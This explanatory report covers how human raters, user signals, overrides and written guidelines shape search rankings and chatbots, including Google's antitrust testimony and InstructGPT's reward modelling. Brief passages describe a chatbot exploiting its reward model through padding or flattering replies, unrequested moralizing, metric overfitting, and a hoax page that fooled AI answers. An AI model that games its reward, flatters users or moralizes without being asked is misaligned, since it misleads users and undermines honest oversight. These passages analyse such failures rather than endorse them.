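# Human feedback in deployed chatbots and search ranking: where people intervene and what it means for claims of autonomy

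## Where can people intervene in a search engine or chatbot that is already in use?

A search engine takes a query and returns web pages in order of likely usefulness. A chatbot takes a message and composes a reply. Both respond automatically, usually within seconds, without an employee writing each answer. But people keep working on these products for as long as the products exist. They grade search results, compare and rewrite chatbot replies, decide which changes go live, take down bad answers and write the rules for this work. Users also contribute, deliberately when they press a thumbs-down button and often without thinking about it when they click a link.

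These interventions differ in speed and reach. Staff can quickly remove one answer without changing anything else, while a new batch of grades may have no effect until the next version comes out, and then affect every answer at once.

### Ranking models and language models

The core of a search engine is a ranking model, which scores each candidate document for the query so that the engine can sort them. The score depends on signals, which are clues such as the words on the page or the number of good pages that link to it. The weight of each signal varies with the query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* gives the example that freshness counts for more in a search for current news than in one for a dictionary definition. Engineers used to write scoring formulas by hand, but researchers now commonly train the model on examples, each consisting of a query, a document and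 a grade for how well the two match. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its scores, until documents with high grades tend to score higher than those with low ones.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback in text generation, give the standard description. For a message $x$, the probability of a reply $y$ is a product of smaller probabilities, one for each successive word or word fragment given everything before it:

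$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the first round of training picks the values that make a huge body of existing text as probable as possible. How often a statement appears in that text therefore matters directly, while its truth matters only indirectly. *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, a Scientific American essay from ChatGPT's early days, gives the toy example of a model trained on seven sentences about bears. Three of the seven are "Bears are secretly robots", so the model favors that sentence. Developers therefore add post-training, a further round that uses people's judgments to help make the text predictor answer as the developer wants.

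The parameters of a chatbot or search engine normally stay fixed after release, so a correction that one user types does not change the answers everyone else gets. Changing the parameters with new data is called retraining. Search engines need retraining, or at least new relevance judgments, because the web changes. Carterette and Jones point out in *Evaluating Web Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* that documents vanish or go out of date and people's queries change, so a relevance judgment that was right when someone made it may be wrong later. A model with fixed parameters can still give new answers, because a search engine keeps adding pages to its index and a language model can receive new web pages along with the question.

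Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of some results pages, combine the two kinds of model. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) relays Google's own account. The ranking systems return results, and the language model receives snippets from them and may run related searches. It then writes a summary with links to pages that support it. A summary can therefore be wrong because a bad page ranked well or because the model misstated a good one. WashU (2026) reported that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026, and that Overviews appeared on 13.7% of them. About 11% of the 98,020 checkable claims in those Overviews lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them.

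### Raters, users and "editorial judgments"

A rater is a person paid to judge outputs against written guidelines. According to Google's public overview of its rater program, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), about 16,000 raters work on Google Search through outside vendors, roughly 7,000 of them in North America. They must pass a test on the guidelines. Google asks them to set aside their own opinions and represent people in their region, so a rater's grade is an estimate of what those people would find useful.

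Users know what they wanted but aren't trained to judge results. Their feedback, called a user signal, may be deliberate, like a thumbs-down, or the company may infer it from behavior such as a click, an abandoned search, or a long pause before choosing a link. User signals are plentiful and cost little to collect, but they are hard to interpret. A click may mean that the page was good or only that its title was tempting. A rater's grade has a fixed meaning, but the rater may have misunderstood what the searcher wanted.

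The search industry's term for a rater's recorded verdict is "editorial judgment", and some companies call the raters "editors". *User Behavior Driven Ranking without Editorial Judgments*, by Moon, Dupret and colleagues at Yahoo and Microsoft, uses the phrase this way and contrasts such judgments with logs of users' clicks. For example, a rater might grade a document "good" for a particular query, on a scale from "perfect" to "bad". The grade doesn't change the document and has nothing to do with journalism. People in the same debates also use "editorial" in its ordinary sense, which is confusing. When Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist who worked on the Washington University audit, speaks of Google's "editorial control" over what people read, he means power over content, not relevance grades.

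### The five points of intervention

Raters' judgments can serve as training data. In search, these are mostly grades, but raters also supply simple facts, such as the language a page is written in, an example Google gives. For chatbots, Fernandes and colleagues list scores, rankings of alternative replies, corrected texts and written comments. Developers can train a model directly on the replies that people approved, or first train a reward model, which predicts how people would score a reply. Either way, the chatbot stays the same until developers release a retrained version, and then any answer may change because all answers depend on the same parameters.

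In its overview, Google writes that no single rating directly affects how a page ranks, and that ratings improve its systems by supplying "positive and negative examples". Both can be true because a rater who gives a page the lowest grade does not directly lower that page's rank, but thousands of such grades can change how the systems score pages that no rater has opened.

The same kind of judgment has a second use, which is to decide whether a change goes live at all. Here no model learns from the grade; people look at the totals and choose. At Google, raters may see two sets of results for the same query, one with the proposed change and one without, and report which they prefer and why. Their grades also feed an overall quality measure, the IS score. Engineers then try the change on a small share of real users, usually starting at about 0.1%, and compare their behavior with that of a control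 group. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives the totals for 2023:

- 719,326 search quality tests with raters
- 124,942 side-by-side experiments
- 16,871 experiments on live traffic
- 4,781 launches

Engineers and data scientists approve or reject each change, with legal and privacy experts also involved. An approved change takes effect at launch for every query it applies to.

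An override is a change that staff make to one output, or to a class of outputs, without retraining. They may block a page, delete an answer or stop the AI summary from appearing for certain searches. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without mentioning that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Google removed those summaries the same month, according to The Independent. Android Authority noted that the removal covered only specific flagged phrases and did not affect other health searches. Overrides can also be broad. Google aims to show no Overviews for hard news, and a chatbot's staff can change every conversation that uses a given system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, by editing it.

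Outsiders can give feedback on search rankings, but they cannot order an override. Google opened a new feedback route for website owners in November 2026. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a way for engineers to find systemic faults, not an appeal process for individual sites.

In live takeover or review, a person intervenes during the exchange. For example, an employee may take over a customer-service chat from the bot or approve a drafted reply before the customer sees it. The effect is immediate and usually limited to that answer or conversation. People cannot intervene this way in ordinary web search. Google's systems sort results in under half a second, billions of times a day, and the company states that people do not choose or arrange them.

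Written guidelines underlie all of these interventions. Company staff write them, and raters and reviewers apply them. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the current edition of Google's manual for raters is dated September 11, 2025 and runs to 182 pages. The manual defines the grades, so a change in its wording can change what counts as a good result. Since January 2025, for example, raters can give the lowest page-quality grade to pages whose main content comes from automated tools and adds little value. Some revisions respond to problems in the product, and others to difficulties raters have had. Google has explained that it added examples of misleading pages and hoaxes in 2017, and that in 2020 it gave new advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful, one of the concepts raters found hard. Guidelines have the widest reach of these interventions,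 but they act slowly, because a new sentence has no effect until people judge by it and their judgments reach a training run or a launch decision. Companies also write policies on spam and forbidden content, which guide overrides in the same way.

| Point of intervention | Who acts | When the effect appears | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments as training data | Raters; users, through their signals | After the next retraining and release | Potentially every answer |
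| Judgments for release decisions | Raters and test users supply evidence; engineers and analysts decide | At launch, or never if they reject the change | Every answer that the change affects |
| Override | Company staff | As soon as staff apply it | One answer or a class of answers |
| Live takeover or review | A person on duty | At once | One answer or one conversation |
| Written guidelines | Staff who write the rules | Once raters and reviewers judge by the new text | Potentially every answer, indirectly |

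### One false answer at each of the five points

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. It described an invented contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. Within 24 hours both Google and ChatGPT were presenting the article's claims as fact, Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

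The speed suggests that no retraining was involved. Google's summaries draw on current search results, and ChatGPT very probably found the page through a web search too. Training data could still help with the next such case. Google's guidelines give the lowest quality grade to pages with a deceptive purpose, and enough of these grades could train a ranking model to demote self-made "best of" lists. But a rater would first have to notice the hoax, and might have been reassured by the author's reputation, since Germain really is a BBC reporter. There was also little to rank above the page. Google (2024) described the same difficulty after an Overview recommended eating rocks. Hardly any serious pages discussed the question, so the Overview drew on a satirical one. For a chatbot, it would be more useful to train it to treat a lone source with caution, which raters could encourage by preferring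 replies that do so.

Tests before release would probably have missed the problem. A rating task at Google may use a sample of a few hundred searches, and hardly anyone had ever asked which journalists eat the most hot dogs. Google said the rocks question was similarly rare. Before launching Overviews, it had tried typical queries, run the feature on part of its traffic and asked people to attack it, but odd answers still appeared once millions of people were using it. A test set of planted falsehoods would have a better chance of catching the problem, but someone would have to think of building one.

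An override could have removed the hot dog answer in Google or ChatGPT, but it would not have affected other falsehoods. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers with a gift for hula-hooping, and Google's Overview described their feats when the interviewer looked them up during the conversation. A broader override would withhold the summary whenever the evidence for it is thin. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026) quotes a Google job advertisement for similar work, which includes deciding whether summaries are fit to display.

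In Germain's account, nobody at either company reviewed the reply before the person asking saw it. A reviewer with a minute to check might have caught the joke, but this would have helped only that one person.

In May 2026 Google revised its spam policies to state explicitly that they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Automated systems look for violations, human reviewers step in when necessary, and offending sites can be ranked lower or removed from the results. Google can therefore act against the hot dog and hula hoop examples, and against companies that rank their own products first, if a person or an automated system detects them. The policies do not apply to ChatGPT. Germain reported that Google and OpenAI both told him they knew of the problem and were working on it.

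## How do raters' scores shape search results?

Google staff use raters' grades when deciding which search changes to launch, and several of the models that rank pages are trained on those grades. Google has described the launch decisions publicly for years. Much of what outsiders know about the training came out in the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states brought against the company in 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), which records the October 18 testimony of Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, contains the fullest public account of how Google measures the quality of its results.

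Some details will have changed since. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the case, records that Nayak told an expert working for Google that the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models.

### From grades to the IS score

Google asks raters for two grades. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, on a five-step scale from Lowest to Highest. Needs Met measures how useful a result is for a particular search, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Raters can give Fully Meets only when the searcher clearly wants one specific result and the page is that result. In Google's example, someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman". A page about the Turkish city of Batman may be excellent, but it fails to meet the need because hardly anyone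 in Anaheim is looking for the city.

The IS ("information satisfaction") score combines relevance and reliability in a number from 0 to 100. As Nayak described the process, Google's roughly 16,000 raters grade the results for a sample of queries by the standards of their manual, which then ran to about 160 pages. Google combines the grades into a score for each query, then combines those scores into one for the whole sample. The sample is meant to represent the searches people actually make, so Google treats the final score as a measure of its search engine's overall quality.

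Google's rater program grew from "more than 10,000" raters in 2020, according to Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, to 16,000 in 2023. The raters' manual went from 170 pages to 181 in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*. The current edition, from September 2025, added examples of how to grade newer features such as AI Overviews, though Google described the update as minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

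A result's position also matters. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, lists the weights for one version of the score, IS4@5, which covers the first five positions on the results page. Douglas Oard was an expert witness for the government's side. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, so the second result counts half as much as the first and the fifth counts a fifth as much. The exact formula is not public, but a weighted average of the five grades $g_1$ to $g_5$ gives the idea:

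$$\text{query score} = \frac{1\,g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 + 0.33\,g_3 + 0.25\,g_4 + 0.2\,g_5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.2}$$

If the grades, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, are 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 from top to bottom, the query scores about 56. Swapping the first two results lowers the score to about 52, while swapping the last two lowers it by less than half a point. The five positions include features such as answer boxes as well as ordinary links, so when a box is at the top of the page, even a big improvement in the links below it may barely change the score.

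The score for the whole query set moves much less than the score for one query, because most changes don't affect most queries. Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by roughly half a point, which he called a pretty significant difference. In the invented example above, the top two results would have to trade places on about one query in nine to lower the score by the same amount.

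Google sets yearly targets for IS and for a separate page-quality metric. Such targets make sense only if a higher score means people find search more useful, which Nayak said Google had long believed "almost as an article of faith". Its data scientists eventually checked by comparing changes in IS with changes in how much people used search. Usage rose and fell with the score, roughly linearly over the range they studied, although users could hardly have noticed any single change. This is decent evidence for the score, but it is hard to say how strong, because Google's lawyers redacted the size of the effect and usage is an indirect measure. A person may also search more often because the first attempt failed.

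### Deciding what to launch

Google's engineers use raters' scores even before they have a change to test. In a 2022 deposition that Oard quotes, Nayak said that staff often look at queries with low IS scores to work out what the system is missing. Once they propose a fix, raters compare the results with and without it. In Sullivan's example, a rater judging results for "carrot cake recipe" considers how easy the instructions are to follow and whether the pictures help, then looks up the author to see whether other cooking sites take them seriously.

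Google combines ratings with other evidence, as it did in a 2017 decision about Navboost, a part of the ranking system that stores which results people clicked for past queries. Engineers wanted to cut its data from 18 months of clicks to 13. Nayak described the experiments under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). The team ran an evaluation on randomly chosen traffic, a side-by-side test with evaluators, and a live experiment that mixed both versions' results into a single list. Users didn't know which version had supplied which link, so their clicks gave the engineers a fairly direct comparison.

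The experiments found no meaningful difference in quality, so Google launched the change, which let it process about a third less data. Raters' judgments can therefore be useful even when they reveal no improvement, since they can show that a more efficient system is no worse. When deciding whether to launch a change, Google also considers the live results, how much computing capacity the change needs, whether it slows search down and how much complexity it adds.

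Google used raters for 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments in 2019, by Sullivan's count. These totals had nearly doubled by 2023, while live experiments stayed at about 17,000 a year and launches increased by about a third. If Google counted the same way in both years, it was collecting more human judgments for each change it launched.

### Why Google does not simply follow the clicks

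In court, Google's lawyer asked Nayak why the company uses raters when it can already learn from live traffic. Nayak answered that live traffic can be "extremely misleading", especially about page quality. Google has found that page quality is slightly anticorrelated with clicks. When engineers slightly improve the quality of the pages Google shows, live experiments tend to come out a little worse.

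Nayak gives clickbait as the reason. If Google moves a poor page with a sensational headline down the results, some users still go looking for it, and the change counts as a loss in the live experiment. A company that launched every change that won its live experiment would probably promote clickbait. Raters have instructions to examine the page itself and its author's reputation, so their grades can favor a change that does worse on clicks.

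Google therefore sometimes follows its guidelines when they conflict with users' short-term behavior. Nayak maintained that better pages benefit users in the long term. That is plausible, but the usage studies described above only partly support it, because they tested the IS score as a whole and not page quality separately.

Clicks have other weaknesses. People can click only on what the search engine shows them, and they tend to click on whatever is at the top. The notes from the U.S. Department of Justice describe an early signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. In a search for "currency conversion", the first link might get more clicks because it was first, and rewarding it for those clicks would preserve the existing order. A Google engineer later developed a version of the signal that corrected for position. Nayak also said in the call that clicks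 are easy to manipulate.

Unless engineers compensate, a ranking based on clicks also favors old pages, which have had years to collect clicks, over better pages published that morning. Rare queries, which the industry calls the long tail, have few clicks or none, so a handful of accidental clicks can distort their rankings.

Google still needs click data. Nayak agreed that the company could not train RankBrain, the first of its deep-learning ranking models, on raters' data alone. Sixteen thousand raters can grade only a tiny part of the results from billions of searches a day. Google relies on users' behavior to cover far more searches, and raters' grades help correct for misleading clicks.

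### How grades train a ranking model

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) defines text ranking as producing an ordered list of texts in response to a query. Only the order matters, not the exact scores, so a common way to train a ranking model is with pairs of documents.

Suppose that raters gave document $a$ a higher grade than document $b$ for the same query, and that the model currently scores them $s_a$ and $s_b$. A standard pairwise loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

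$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}\right)$$

If the model scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2, it has them in the wrong order and the loss is about 1.31. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that $s_a$ rises and $s_b$ falls. Once $a$ scores 2.5 and $b$ scores 1, the loss is only about 0.20, and this pair has little further effect on training. Five results with five different grades yield ten such pairs, and a training set contains many queries.

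The model uses the same parameters to score every page, so what it learns from one pair affects how it scores others. If raters consistently prefer pages that answer the question over pages that merely repeat its words, the model will tend to score the first kind higher, even for queries no rater has seen. This is the textbook method, and Google's may differ.

Search companies were training models on raters' grades, which Yahoo's researchers called "editorial judgments", well before the current generation of AI. Google adopted machine learning comparatively late. Nayak testified that for about a decade its engineers mostly wrote ranking formulas by hand so they could find the cause when something went wrong. Grades are mainly useful for measuring the results of such formulas. From 2015 Google relied much more on trained models and could then use grades as training data on a larger scale.

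By the time of the trial, six important components of Google's search system depended on ratings in some way. An exhibit by Google's own expert, Edward Fox, lists them, and Oard reproduced it with the relevant passages marked.

| Component | What it does | How raters' grades come in |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Uses stored clicks on results for past queries | Training sets the parameters of its formulas to maximize the IS ratings of the resulting rankings |
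| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 documents | Fine-tuning on IS ratings, after training on queries and clicks |
| DeepRank | Ranks with the help of BERT, a language model that interprets words in context | Fine-tuning on IS ratings, after training on user data |
| QBST | Like Navboost, draws on memorized data | Ratings train the step that integrates it into the ranking |
| Term weighting | Weighs the importance of individual terms | Ratings train the step that integrates it into the ranking |
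| RankEmbedBERT | Finds documents whose meaning is close to that of the query | Fine-tuning on ratings, after training on queries and clicks |

Fine-tuning is a second, usually smaller round of training on more carefully chosen data. In the first round, RankBrain learns from clicks what people tend to choose. In the second, it learns from raters' grades to favor what the guidelines define as a good result. Even Navboost, a set of records of user behavior, depends on raters for the settings that determine how those records affect the ranking. Both users and raters shape these components, so it is misleading to describe one as driven only by users or only by raters.

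Through RankEmbedBERT, a rater's grade for one query can affect which pages Google even considers for another query that uses different words. The model turns each query and document into a list of numbers that act as coordinates, and training places documents near the queries they answer. When a new query comes in, the system looks for documents close to it. This helps most with rare queries, which have little click data.

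Google does not leave ranking entirely to these models. It explained in a 2019 internal presentation, raised in the cross-examination, that deep learning models were "still a black box". Nayak agreed that handing ranking over to them entirely would be risky and would make the system very hard to control. The models' outputs go into a ranking function that engineers understand, along with other signals such as page quality. A rating therefore affects search results only by changing a model's parameters, and the model's output is only one of the signals that determine the ranking.

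### In what sense ratings do not "directly" affect ranking

Google has often denied that raters decide how pages rank. Sullivan's 2020 post includes the heading "Ratings are not used directly for search ranking" and explains that ratings help Google measure how well its systems are working. Google (2023) repeated that ratings "don't directly influence ranking" about a month after Nayak testified that Google uses ratings to fine-tune its models.

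The court later relied on that testimony. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's September *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found that RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT rely mainly on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. Mehta was deciding what Google must share with competitors after the court had found it to be an illegal monopolist. Google has to share the queries and clicks behind these models, but the government's side conceded that Google may keep the raters' scores, so a competitor that wants similar scores will need its own raters.

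Both accounts are accurate if "directly" has the narrow meaning described earlier. A low grade in a training set can change how a model scores many pages, possibly including the graded page, but the grade does not itself lower that page's ranking.

Human judgments are built into Google's ranking, so Google's denial is a poor answer for anyone asking whether people influence it. The denial is a fair answer for website owners, who usually want to know whether a rater can ruin their site's ranking. The 2020 post is especially easy to misread because it describes measurement as the purpose of ratings and leaves out training. The current wording in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) is better because it mentions both measurement and the use of ratings as examples for improving search engines.

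The guidelines themselves are also misunderstood. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google wrote that they are "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026). Nayak had told the court that they are in a sense Google's "product spec". Both statements can be true. The guidelines describe the results Google wants, but site owners can't learn from them which signals the system uses or how much each one counts.

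### Teaching to the test

Using the same kind of grades to train a system and to measure it creates a problem that Oard called "teaching to the test". The issue arose from Google's comparisons with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which Google's raters grade the results of both. Nayak guessed that Google had been ahead by three to four IS points at various times, and Fox put the difference at about 3.9. A lead of three to four points is six to eight times the loss that Nayak attributed to deleting Wikipedia.

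Oard argued that the true gap between Google and Microsoft was smaller, because Google tunes its components to do well on IS and Microsoft doesn't, so the test favors Google. A model trained on raters' grades will also pick up their habits and blind spots along with their good judgment. According to a 2021 Google document, for example, raters sometimes undervalue fresh results for queries that call for them. A model trained on such grades could earn a higher IS score by ranking older pages higher, while serving its users worse. Testing it on new queries might not expose the problem, because the new grades would come from raters with the same habit.

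The comparison had other flaws. Google's raters judged the results as they would look on a phone, although an internal document from 2020 described Google and Bing as comparable on desktop computers. In one kind of test, Bing did not receive the user's location, which put it at a disadvantage whenever location mattered. A smaller Google lead over Bing would help Oard's argument that Fox had understated the value of user data, because user data could then explain a larger share of that lead. But the objection doesn't depend on their dispute, and Google's own list of components supports its premise.

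The usage studies partly answer this, because if people search more when IS goes up, the score must be measuring something besides raters' habits. But those studies compared versions of Google with one another, so they give little reason to trust a comparison with Bing. They also covered a limited range of changes, and the link may not hold as engineers keep tuning models to the same score. Google staff seem to have been aware of this risk. An internal document from 2021 calls the score "an approximation of user utility" and urges readers to look for real value to users, with support from other metrics. Live experiments are one such check, because users aren't applying the rater guidelines when they click, but clickbait also does well in them.

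## How do people's comparisons and rewrites change a chatbot?

Unlike a ranking model, which only sorts existing pages, a chatbot has to write its reply. Developers therefore ask people for good replies that the chatbot can imitate. They also ask people to compare replies, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score replies that nobody has read.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a family of models it built from the text predictor GPT-3 in the year ChatGPT came out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in enough detail to trace how a rater's judgment affects the finished model.

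### Demonstrations and rewrites

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and had them write the replies a good assistant would give. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts, or user messages. The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased requests as plain instructions.

Training on these demonstrations works like the first round of training on existing text, except that it makes the rater's words more probable. A model trained only on existing text may continue a question with more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists. After training on thousands of demonstrations, an answer becomes the more likely continuation.

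A rewrite works in the same way. The rater corrects the chatbot's draft, and the chatbot is then trained to imitate the corrected text. The two versions can also count as a comparison, since the rater evidently preferred the new one.

Raters can also write down what is wrong with a reply. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers gave a language model the original reply and a person's comment on it, and had the model draft several revisions. They used a scoring function to pick the revision that best took account of the comment, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen revisions. A short comment could in this way become a full demonstration that no person had written. The method needs a capable model. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest about 1%.

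Demonstrations take a long time to write, and each one shows one acceptable reply but not how much worse another would have been. Comparisons provide that information, and choosing between two replies is usually quicker than writing one.

### From a preference to a number

The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on preference comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. If replies $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

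$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $A$ has a reward of 1.2 and $B$ has a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers $A$ is about 0.73. The loss is the same pairwise loss that trains a ranking model, but it compares replies instead of web pages. If the rater chooses $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rater chooses $B$, training changes the two rewards almost three times as strongly as it would for $A$.

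Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that their raters' demonstrations averaged zero. The reward also doesn't measure truth separately from preference. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer $A$, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1, whether the other 27 had poor taste or had spotted a factual error in $A$.

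To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the training set yielded at least about 200,000 comparisons. The pairs overlapped heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

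The researchers also tested whether the reward model had only learned the quirks of individual raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the preferences of raters they hadn't. The drop is small, but all the raters had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

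### Training the chatbot against the reward model

The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts for this step with no human labels, so raters' opinions affected it only through the reward model.

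The chatbot does not simply maximize the reward. Leaving aside one extra term, training maximizes the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot now gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, which had learned only from demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it.

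In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1. A gushing reply has a reward of 2.0, but the chatbot is now 150 times as likely as the starting model to produce it. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the total is 1.5. A plainer reply has a reward of 1.8 and is only three times as likely as it was under the starting model, so its penalty is about 0.1. Its total is 1.7, which is higher than the gushing reply's.

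The reward lets the chatbot get beyond imitating demonstrations, but training on the reward alone would push it toward replies that the reward model overrates. For instance, if raters usually preferred longer replies because these were more complete, the reward model might give high scores to padding. Its scores are least reliable for replies unlike any that raters have compared, and training without the penalty tends to produce such replies. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this "overoptimization".

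The size of $\beta$ also determines how strongly a mild preference changes the chatbot's replies. In theory, the best possible chatbot under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the earlier rewards of 1.2 for reply $A$ and 0.2 for reply $B$, $A$'s probability relative to $B$'s rises by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. At the smaller value, $B$ can almost disappear even though roughly a quarter of raters would have preferred it.

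The extra term rewards the chatbot for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in ordinary text greatly reduced these declines, and raters did not like the replies any less.

### What InstructGPT showed, and what has changed

Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). That share fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, so careful prompting could recover only part of the benefit.

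These figures measure raters' preferences, which the training also aimed to satisfy. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, and raters who had contributed no training data gave similar verdicts. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text: 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and it sometimes answered as if a false premise were true.

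Developers now also use reinforcement learning on a large scale with automatic graders, such as tests that check whether a program runs correctly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company used to advise its models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. People's comparisons probably matter most where no automatic test exists, as with tone or the decision to refuse a request.

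### The task as Gemini's raters describe it

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One of them worked on five projects, including Google's chatbot Gemini. She received a prompt, either from a user or synthetic, and two replies. She chose the reply that better fitted the guidelines and rated it for any violations. She also had to judge whether it was true and cited accurate sources. Occasionally she had to try to stump the model.

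Some raters also edited replies. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who worked on an AI shopping search product, recalled entering details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. Another former GlobalLogic worker, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, compared the job to grading a high school paper plagiarized from the internet.

The woman with five projects said the raters had no idea how their work was being used. Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". As with search, that could be narrowly true even if ratings train a reward model. We can't tell from the raters' accounts whether Google used any particular batch of ratings for training, testing or both.

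The guidelines also changed during the work. According to the same investigation, GlobalLogic told raters in April 2025 that a model could repeat hate speech or sexually explicit material supplied by the user, as long as it did not generate such material itself. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed, but for raters, a reply that repeated a user's slur was a violation in January and acceptable by spring. If both verdicts went into training data, they would give a reward model conflicting examples.

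### OpenAI's Model Spec as a written standard

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's staff use it for training, evaluation and internal decisions, and they write it mainly for people to read, not models. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

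The values, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, are:

- faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the others
- harm minimization
- honesty and transparency
- human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care for the people affected and for the quality of the work

These values are too broad to settle many comparisons on their own, so the Spec includes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user can change.

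The Spec also contains pairs of good and bad replies, which a rater could use almost as an answer key. In one older example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides the plan, while the violation begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Some raters following their own consciences might prefer the second reply, but a rater applying the Spec would have to choose the first. A reward model trained on many such choices would give lower scores to unrequested moralizing on other subjects too.

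The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new example about flattery, in which someone who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply explains what supporters and critics think, while the bad one quietly takes the Democratic side. Mowshowitz notes that the bad reply is the one to give if all you want is a thumbs-up, so here the written standard works against user approval. Users can still ask openly for a particular point of view, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), but the model should not guess one from what it thinks they want to hear.

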